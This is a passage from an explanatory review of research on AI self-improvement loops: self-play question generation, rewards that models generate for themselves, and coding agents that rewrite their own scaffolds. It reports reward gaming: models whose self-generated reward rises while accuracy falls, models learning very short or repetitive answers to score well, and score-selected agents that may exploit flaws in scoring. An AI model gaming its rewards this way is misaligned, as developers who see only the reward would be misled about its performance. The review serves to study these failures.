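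The proposer's questions also become narrower. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so the proposer can avoid it by rephrasing the same problem or changing the numbers. Li, Huang and colleagues found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of the training data from round five, and that the penalty had split the most common type into 22 groups. R-Diverse instead translates each question into a short program that would solve it, then compares the program with those from earlier rounds. GPT-4o judged 53% of R-Diverse's questions in its last round to be repeats of earlier ones, compared with 84% for R-Zero. Removing R-Diverse's memory of earlier rounds lowered its final score by three points.

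In R-Quest, invalid questions seem to do more harm than repetitive ones. When the researchers removed only the check for invalid questions, performance collapsed in the later rounds. It declined more gently, and stayed above the untrained model's, when they removed only the check for repetition. A stricter repetition check made the questions more diverse but lowered the maths scores. The researchers suspect that it discarded harder versions of familiar problems.

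R-Quest achieved this with some outside help. Before the first round, the researchers trained the solver to recognise invalid questions using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. This training raised the maths score by only 0.9 points, but it gave the loop a better verifier for all ten rounds. The solver's judgement improved further during the loop, and when the researchers froze the judge instead, the best score was 1.7 points lower.

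The solver may also eventually reach the limit of what its base model can learn. The evidence for this is weaker, because none of these experiments isolated this effect. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and began to decline later in R-Zero, which is consistent with such a limit. But larger models also write better questions and give more reliable labels, which could produce the same pattern.

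### A long run with an exact checker

An exact checker eliminates wrong labels, so any problems that remain have other causes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The solver, the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, tried to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each unproved theorem, a proposer wrote a simpler related one for practice. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated the practice theorem was. The loop ran for about 200 rounds, far longer than R-Zero or R-Quest.

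The exact checker also makes harder problems worth setting. Bailey and colleagues gave the largest rewards for theorems that the solver rarely proved, such as once in eight attempts. Lean can verify the one correct proof, so the solver can learn from problems it can barely solve. Under R-Zero's majority vote, a single correct answer among eight would usually lose to a more common wrong one.

After enough rounds of self-play, the model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had an advantage, since it had trained on these same theorems and tried each of them many hundreds of times. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, so the base model could learn more than ordinary training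 had taught it.

Improvement still slowed. To estimate where it would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here C is the number of proof attempts, R₀ the share proved at the start, C_mid the midpoint of the rise, B its steepness and A the ceiling. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, about seven percentage points above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The estimate changed little when the researchers left out the last 30% of the data, but no one has run the loop long enough to confirm the ceiling.

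The researchers also altered the proposer to see what sustained the gains. Without the guide, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B", some of them very long. The solver proved many more practice theorems but fewer of the target ones, and the fitted ceiling fell slightly, to 65.5%. When the proposer also lost access to the unproved theorems, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer avoided this decay, but the solver soon mastered everything the proposer could write and ran short of practice material.

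The solver's training method also mattered. With one common method, the solver's attempts became almost identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. Neither outcome earned the proposer a reward, so the proposer stopped learning. In that run, self-play did essentially nothing to raise the ceiling, even though the verifier was perfect.

### What the games show

In board games, a self-improvement loop can pass human level by a wide margin before it levels off. AlphaZero trained without using human play, so its progress had no particular cause to slow at human level. A plateau is therefore reassuring about danger only if there is also reason to think it will occur at a safe level of capability.

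But games are unusually favourable to this kind of loop. Go is a "tightly constrained game of perfect information", as the World Economic Forum (2017) put it, and a computer can simulate millions of games exactly. In language-model loops, the variety of a proposer's questions stagnates early, and *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that this happens because, unlike in games, there are no fixed rules to check the questions against. Most research is harder still to check, because an experiment can take weeks and its result may be ambiguous.

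AlphaZero's gains were also confined to the game it played. The same method learned Go, chess and shogi, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Better play helped AlphaZero improve at the same game, but it didn't help AlphaZero design a better learning algorithm, a larger network or a faster chip. People did that work, so AlphaZero's training curves don't measure the returns to AI research.

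Research also requires judging whether a problem is worth solving. Go players don't have to make this judgement, because the rules define winning and make it the aim. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is useful. Bailey and colleagues' unguided proposer produced thousands of theorems with correct proofs that did little to help the solver prove its target theorems. An AI system doing research would need to choose good questions as well as check its answers, and the kind of checker that made AlphaZero possible only checks answers.

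## Rewards a model generates for itself

Answer keys and proof checkers exist for only a few kinds of work, so developers have also tried letting the model supply the reward. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer, which it uses to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from the model's own grading, from agreement among its answers, or from its confidence in each answer. None of these methods adds outside information about which answers are right, but all three have raised test scores.

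### Grading, voting and confidence

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Meta's open model Llama 2 70B grade its own answers to instructions, then trained it to prefer the ones it had graded higher. A typical grading prompt, reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), awards up to five points, including one for relevant information, another for covering much of the question and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. After three rounds of training, Llama 2 beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. It also became a better grader, which should slow the decline in gains from round to round. But three rounds are too few to find where the gains stop, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025)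 reports that such methods did poorly on mathematics.

Voting suits mathematics better, because it is easy to tell whether two final answers match. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test problems themselves but without their answers. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, ŷ₁ to ŷ₆₄, and the most common one, y*, serves as the label. The reward is

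$$R(\hat{y}_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = y^{*} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, going from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

Part of this improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 32.5% on the second hardest. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably losing marks for reasons other than difficulty, such as overlong answers or missing final answers. Training cut the average length of its answers on the easiest level from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised its accuracy there to 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy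 rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

Confidence can replace the vote. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses a measure called self-certainty. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely, and averages the result over the answer:

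$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here x is the problem, y the answer, |y| its length in tokens and π the model. D_KL is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The model therefore gets a higher reward when it is more confident about the next token, whether or not the final answer is right.

### When the majority is wrong

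Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a problem 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and other answers the remaining 20%. With 64 attempts, that wrong answer will nearly always win the vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that an idealised update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, the probabilities change as follows:

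| Updates | Wrong answer, training on the vote | Right answer, training on the vote | Right answer, training on an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 93% |

The average reward is the share of answers that agree with the majority, so it rises from 50% to 97% while accuracy falls from 30% to 2%. A developer who could see only the reward would think training was going well.

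Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong votes often do less harm than this. On AIME 2024, the voted answer was initially right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were scattered, so when the voted answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward. In the example above, only 20% of the rewards would be correct, because the mistakes are concentrated on one answer.

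But the 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are. When the vote is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward, however scattered the rest are. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes popular wrong answers gaining votes over successive rounds, and corrects them with an outside tool that checks the answers.

### Collapse in longer training

He et al., several of whom had worked on TTRL, compared five self-generated rewards on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 maths problems and tuning each method separately. Early on, training on voted answers matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

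The methods failed in different ways. One rewarded the total probability of an answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model learned to write very short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token answer 0.003%. Two methods that rewarded low uncertainty per token produced repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty lasted longest, but even when the researchers combined the most stable settings they had found for voting, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

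Training on fewer problems prevented the collapse. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more did not. In one test, the researchers picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two other sets of competition problems still rose.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of the number of problems. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model votes among three samples. If it gives answer A with probability p, training pushes it towards A with an average strength of

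$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem drifts towards the answer the model already prefers. But the problems also share some of the model's parameters, such as those behind a preference for a certain format or number. If z_i is the log-odds of answer A on problem i, then

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

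where η is the step size, N the number of problems, λ the strength of the shared parameters and ⟨F⟩ the average push across all problems. The first term settles each problem on its own answer, and it weakens as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes every problem towards the same answer and does not weaken. With enough problems, a chance imbalance has time to grow before the individual answers settle, and the model ends up answering everything the same way.

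In a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models), Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction and made it happen again by restoring that direction. The theory ranked the training runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse, so it can't yet predict a safe number of problems for a large model.

### The sharpening account

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain both why self-generated rewards work and why they stop working. A model can't create information by training on its own output, but it may contain knowledge that it rarely uses. It can easily calculate how probable it finds a given answer, whereas finding the most probable answer among all possible ones can be extremely hard. Training can make such answers easier to produce. The researchers call this sharpening, and define a sharpened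 model π̂ as one that approximately gives the answer its original version would score highest:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

To test the idea, the researchers had seven models each write 50 answers to every problem, then selected the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across six tasks, the selected answers were often better than the models' standard output. Training some of the models on these answers also improved their performance.

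Sharpening helps only where a model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. As with STaR, the model must also already produce some good answers, but Huang, Block and colleagues show that, in theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can relax this second requirement.

He et al. prove a stricter result for voting. If the most common answer to a problem never changes, training converges on giving that answer every time, so final accuracy equals the original model's majority-vote accuracy. But in one TTRL experiment, a model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that level, so the most common answer to some problems must have changed.

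Training on one problem can affect how a model does on others, which may explain the difference. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, it became surer of its initial answer on 22 of them. But when they trained it on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it began to solve two problems it had not trained on. Better habits, such as finishing an answer properly, could spread this way. The TTRL result is therefore compatible with sharpening, but it shows that a model can do better than its original majority vote.

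### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should solve as many problems as the trained one when both get enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Their models had trained with rewards based on true answers or software tests, which should teach more than self-generated rewards can.

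The trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' lead at large k. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. A model trained on solutions from a stronger model did better than the original at every k, so the test can detect added ability.

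A model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The losses may be partly reversible. In the number puzzles studied in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), trained models rarely began with alternative approaches but could still carry them out. Changes aimed at the start of the answer restored up to 38% of the lost variety in solutions without reducing pass@1.

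The clearest gains come from training that does more than mark the model's own attempts right or wrong. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming tasks that the model never solved before training. An all-or-nothing reward would have taught it nothing, so the training first rewarded programs for each test they passed, and only later required them to pass every test. After a long period with almost no successes, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and its success rate rose by nearly 100 percentage points. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, which brought in ability from outside the model. Feedback from an environment may help too. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained models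 kept their lead as the number of attempts grew on tasks that take several steps of interaction.

Longer training alone has less support. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) audited several training recipes, including ProRL v2, which is known for prolonged training. It concludes that reinforcement learning mostly helps models finish their answers and succeed more reliably, and rarely expands the range of problems they can solve.

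By late 2026, much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used 398 prompts to compare an original image model with its trained version. Within 128 tries per prompt, the trained model succeeded on 20 prompts that the original failed, and the original succeeded on three to five that the trained model failed, depending on how the labellers settled disputed cases. When the original got 1,024 tries at each of those 20 prompts, it succeeded on ten, so those ten were not new abilities. No finite number of tries can prove that the original would never solve the other ten.

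Small samples can also exaggerate new abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that only one version of a model had solved in 16 attempts. When the researchers gave that version 256 attempts at each problem, its success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.6%, because the selection had favored problems it had solved by luck.

Combining familiar skills is another borderline case. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on arithmetic puzzles could reuse partial solutions in larger puzzles and in puzzles with unfamiliar structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), training greatly improved separate maths skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. Reinforcement learning can therefore add some ability, though most of the gains in these experiments come from models using existing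 ability more reliably.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that models in this family also improved when the rewards favoured incorrect answers or only checked the format. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

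The review sets out three competing explanations for why Qwen improves when trained on random rewards. One is that the training method limits how much each update can change a token's probability, which favours what the model already tends to do, including Qwen's useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Critics reply that this effect is too small, and that strong models from other families also gain from random rewards. A third possibility is that Qwen had seen the test problems before, and training might help it recall answers it had memorised. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments used different models, prompts and update limits, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

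The prompt alone can also change the starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to formatting, and that one experiment left out the standard instruction to put the final answer in a box. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the required format, as it did for the smaller models in Song and colleagues' experiment.

These results weaken the case that early gains reflect self-improvement. TTRL's largest gains came from the same Qwen family and included MATH-500, where random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. The 21.4-point gain from random rewards can't simply be subtracted from TTRL's gain, because the set-ups differed and TTRL also improved Llama models. But crediting a loop's gain to the model's judgement requires a comparison run with random rewards, and test problems written after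 the model's training data was collected.

The size of these gains seems to depend heavily on what the model learned in pre-training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Early versions barely improved even with true rewards, while later ones did improve with them, and some versions from the middle of training reached high accuracy with random rewards. Similarly, He and colleagues found that models that lasted longer before collapsing under self-generated rewards gained more from training on true answers.

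Suppose a loop raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 50% and then stops, because the model could already produce and recognise right answers to only half the problems. The 20-point gain measures the model's latent ability. It doesn't measure how much work it would take to solve the other half, since the loop never made progress on those problems. The plateau is therefore not evidence that new abilities are hard to discover. A plateau could be such evidence only if the loop had a way to discover them, such as useful feedback on problems the model can't yet solve.

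## Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike a model that grades its own answers, a coding agent gets an outside check on its work, because a computer can run its programs and show what failed. The agent can also edit its own scaffold, the software around the model, because the scaffold is ordinary code. In a typical loop, the agent changes its scaffold, the new version is tested on a set of programming tasks, and versions that do well become starting points for further changes.

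If fixing software and rewriting a scaffold take the same skill, each gain on the tasks should also improve the next rewrite. That would be a small version of the feedback Good described. But the model's weights usually stay frozen, so only part of the improver can improve. And the test scores measure how well an agent fixes software, which may differ from how well it improves agents. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests separating these two abilities by giving each version of the improver the same starting agents and budget, and by noting which parts of the search never change.

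### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Eric Zelikman, the first author of STaR, and three colleagues built an early loop of this kind in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). Their improver is a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, consults a language model, and returns a new version. The improver is itself a program, so it can also take itself as the input:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

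Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how much it improves programs for other tasks. STOP therefore selects directly for skill at improving programs. It relies on the assumption that an improver that is good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself.

The loop could rewrite everything except the model, and its success depended on which model it used. The improver got better over the rounds with a stronger model but not with weaker ones.

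### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with tests. The first agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one to run commands and one to view or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a failed task and described one improvement, which an agent from the archive then implemented in a copy of its own code. The new agent attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and another 140 if it was among the best so far.

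Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, and almost any of them can become a parent later. The chance of choosing agent i is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where α_i is the share of tasks it solves and n_i is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% but has no offspring gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen. This keeps weaker versions in play in case they contain an idea that pays off later.

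Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether scores would have kept rising in a longer run.

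The researchers reran the loop with parts removed to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

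When the first agent made every change, the loop still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. So about 60% of the improvement required only a fixed improver and a good search. The other 40% is evidence that later agents were better at improving agents. Chance probably doesn't explain this difference, at least on Polyglot, where it was 10 points and three runs of the full loop averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the reported repeats cover only the full loop.

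A more direct sign is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full loop and 32.5% when the first agent made every change. Later agents were therefore more reliable at modifying agents, but their successful changes weren't necessarily larger.

The archive mattered even more than the improving agents. Without it, the loop gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because one bad change could spoil everything that followed. People wrote the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not alter either, so much of the system that produced the improvements did not itself improve.

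The improved SWE-bench scaffold also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5% with it, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored slightly below its predecessor with the original scaffold, so the loop had probably removed a handicap in the original tools. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for its tests, raised the Polyglot scores of two Claude models by only 1.2 to 1.3 points. SWE-bench and Polyglot both measure programming, so they don't show whether the final agents would also be better at improving agents.

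*MetaRSI / RSI2* tested whether stronger models gain less from a better scaffold by having six frontier models each edit their own, with no other model involved. All six improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.6 to 9.2 points, about as much as a 35-billion-parameter model, which gained 8.3. Claude Opus 5 had started at 84.5%, so even a scaffold that already worked well could be improved.

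### Task skill and skill at improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that score well on coding tasks, on the assumption that they will also produce better successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on finished searches by comparing each agent's own score with the best score that any of its descendants reached. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. In SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Even at 0.44, an agent's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best score.

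Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants so far. The estimate is the share of tests that the clade passes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in the clade of } a}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in the clade of } a}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 30 tests and its two descendants pass 18 and 21. Agent B passes 15 of 30, but its two descendants pass only 12 each. B scores higher than A, 50% against 40%. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, passes 51 of 90 tests (57%), while B's passes 39 of 90 (43%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to build on A. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop working on a bad version early.

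When the researchers weighted agents by how often they had been tested, this estimate correlated at 0.78 with a line's later success on SWE-bench and at 0.63 on Polyglot. Without the weighting, its advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.41.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the older Darwin Gödel Machine raised the same agent's score to 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. Each method used 800 test attempts. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% in 347 hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1% in 2,385.

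An agent whose descendants do well isn't necessarily good at improving agents, however. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code along with its ability to change code, so they can do well because of one good tool that an early agent added. The correlations show that task scores are a poor guide to which agents to build on, but not that agents got better at improving agents during the search.

In a longer run, with 8,000 test attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from the related SWE-bench Lite that were not used in the search, the same agent scored 40.1%, up from its ancestor's 34.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to reflect better programming in general, with perhaps a third specific to the tasks used in the search. With a larger model, GPT-5, the scaffold solved 48.8% of the unseen tasks, roughly matching the 48.3% of a leading human-designed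 agent that ran on Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Improvement without task scores

If task scores are a poor guide, a loop might work without them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) built such a loop, called ELITE, in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In each generation, the agent proposes seven improvements and implements each in a separate copy of itself. It then reads all the working copies, decides which changes fit together, and writes them into a single successor. Automatic checks confirm that the successor runs and can use its tools, but the loop never tests how well it solves programming tasks.

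The researchers compared ELITE with the two earlier systems, giving all three the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The earlier systems guided their search with scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
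| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The earlier systems gained over 26 points on the benchmark used in their search and almost nothing elsewhere. However, their original papers reported broader gains, and in a second comparison using Qwen-3.7-Plus, both gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified. How well the gains generalize seems to depend on the model, the starting scaffold and the tasks. Loops that select agents by score may also reward those that exploit flaws in the scoring.

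ELITE still needed some checking. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the agent's Pro score ended at 59.4%, slightly below where it started.

ELITE clearly plateaued in one run. The first accepted successor raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, but the next four brought it only to 86.7%, and two of them lowered it. The researchers measured these scores after the run, so the loop had not selected for them. The first step produced seven copies, each with a single change, and six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. The starting scaffold therefore probably had a serious weakness that many different changes could fix, and there was much less to gain after it was fixed.

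The plateau also depended on the starting point. When the loop started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the first accepted successor gained only 1.6 points, from 71.7% to 73.3%. The next two together added 6.7 points, and the last three together added another 3.3.

ELITE's later agents showed little sign of being better improvers. In the run with the clear plateau, three of the first five generations produced an accepted successor, compared with two of the last five. One run of ten generations is too short to detect a modest change, but if the agents had been getting much better at improvement, the later ones should have failed less often.

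### A robot that never reached the top shelf

Software is an unusually favourable setting for these loops, because tests are easy to run and a failed test usually shows what went wrong. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, tried a similar loop on a simulated household robot. OpenAI models wrote and revised the robot's software, and could find and install other AI models for it to use. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. A change went live only if it passed physical tests in simulation, including a replay of the failure it was meant to fix. The loop ran for 123 rounds over several weeks and kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the task.

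The early rounds went well. The condiments started out of the robot's view. Once the evaluator reported this correctly, the agent requested a planning model, found a bug in it, and built a search skill around the model. By round 16, the robot looked around when it could not see its target.

Later improvements did not add up, partly because the task was a chain of about fifteen steps. If p_j is the chance of completing step j after all the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing a task with m steps is

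$$S = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m.$$

A task with fifteen steps that each succeed 90% of the time has an overall success rate of only 21%. If an early step always fails, the overall success rate is zero no matter how good the later steps are. The robot also rarely reached those later steps, so the agent had little evidence for improving them. Nearly all the accepted changes were to perception, the first step of every task.

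In each of the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes. Its image model could identify shelves but not tell which was the top one. The agent tried to make up for this by adding geometric rules, until that part of the software had about three thousand lines and 33 adjustable thresholds, but rules that worked from one viewpoint did not work from another. The agent eventually installed models better suited to the problem, but the robot's software never called them.

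Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck. For a change to help, the agent must see the true cause of the failure and have access to whatever needs changing, and the tests must detect the improvement. The search skill is good evidence for this, because the agent succeeded soon after a person corrected the evaluator. People had to repair the testing system about twice for every change the loop accepted.

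It is less certain whether a stronger agent would also have failed. Wang switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to the newer GPT-6 Astra after round 75 and the task still failed, but Astra ran with less reasoning effort than Sol. The experiment was also a single long run without a comparison. It supports the explanation that plateaus come from the setup, at least for tasks with unreliable tests. It provides no evidence about whether agents become better at improving agents, because these agents rewrote the robot's software, not their own.

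### Letting the model design the process

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) came closer to measuring skill at improving, because it varied the improver but kept its task the same. The task was to revise written instructions that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, followed when answering questions. Under a fixed pipeline called SkillOpt, the improver could make only limited edits at set stages, and the pipeline kept an edit only if it raised a validation score. In the other setup, the improver decided what evidence to gather, what to rewrite and when to stop.

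Before any revision, the small model scored 30.6% on a set of maths questions and 66.9% on questions answered from search results.

| Improver | Maths, fixed pipeline | Maths, own process | Search, fixed pipeline | Search, own process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.6% | Could not run it | 65.8% | Could not run it |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.9% | 49.2% | 71.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 65.3% | 72.2% | 75.1% |

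GPT-5.5 did better when it designed its own process than when it used the fixed pipeline, while the medium-sized Qwen3.5-27B did better with the pipeline. Qwen's own process still raised both scores above their starting points. The smallest model could not produce a valid first action without the pipeline.

Replacing the medium model with GPT-5.5 added 2.4 and 0.6 points under the fixed pipeline, but 16.1 and 7.1 points when the improver designed the process. A pipeline written by people can therefore hide most of the difference between a good improver and a mediocre one. Across eight combinations of benchmark and model, the process GPT-5.5 designed beat SkillOpt seven times and tied once. GPT-5.5's existing knowledge doesn't explain this result, because scores fell when it rewrote the maths instructions once without testing them.

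These results fit the contrast in STOP and give some support to the idea that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can design a better improvement procedure than the one people gave it. But this threshold is lower than the one at which gains stop dying out. GPT-5.5 improved another model's instructions, but nothing it produced made GPT-5.5 itself a better improver.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, interpret Xue and Yang's results as a sign that rewriting a scaffold improves performance only up to a limit set by the frozen model. They suggest that new tools can prolong the gains by widening the range of changes an agent can make, but they assume that the model still limits how large the gains can get. They have not tested this experimentally.

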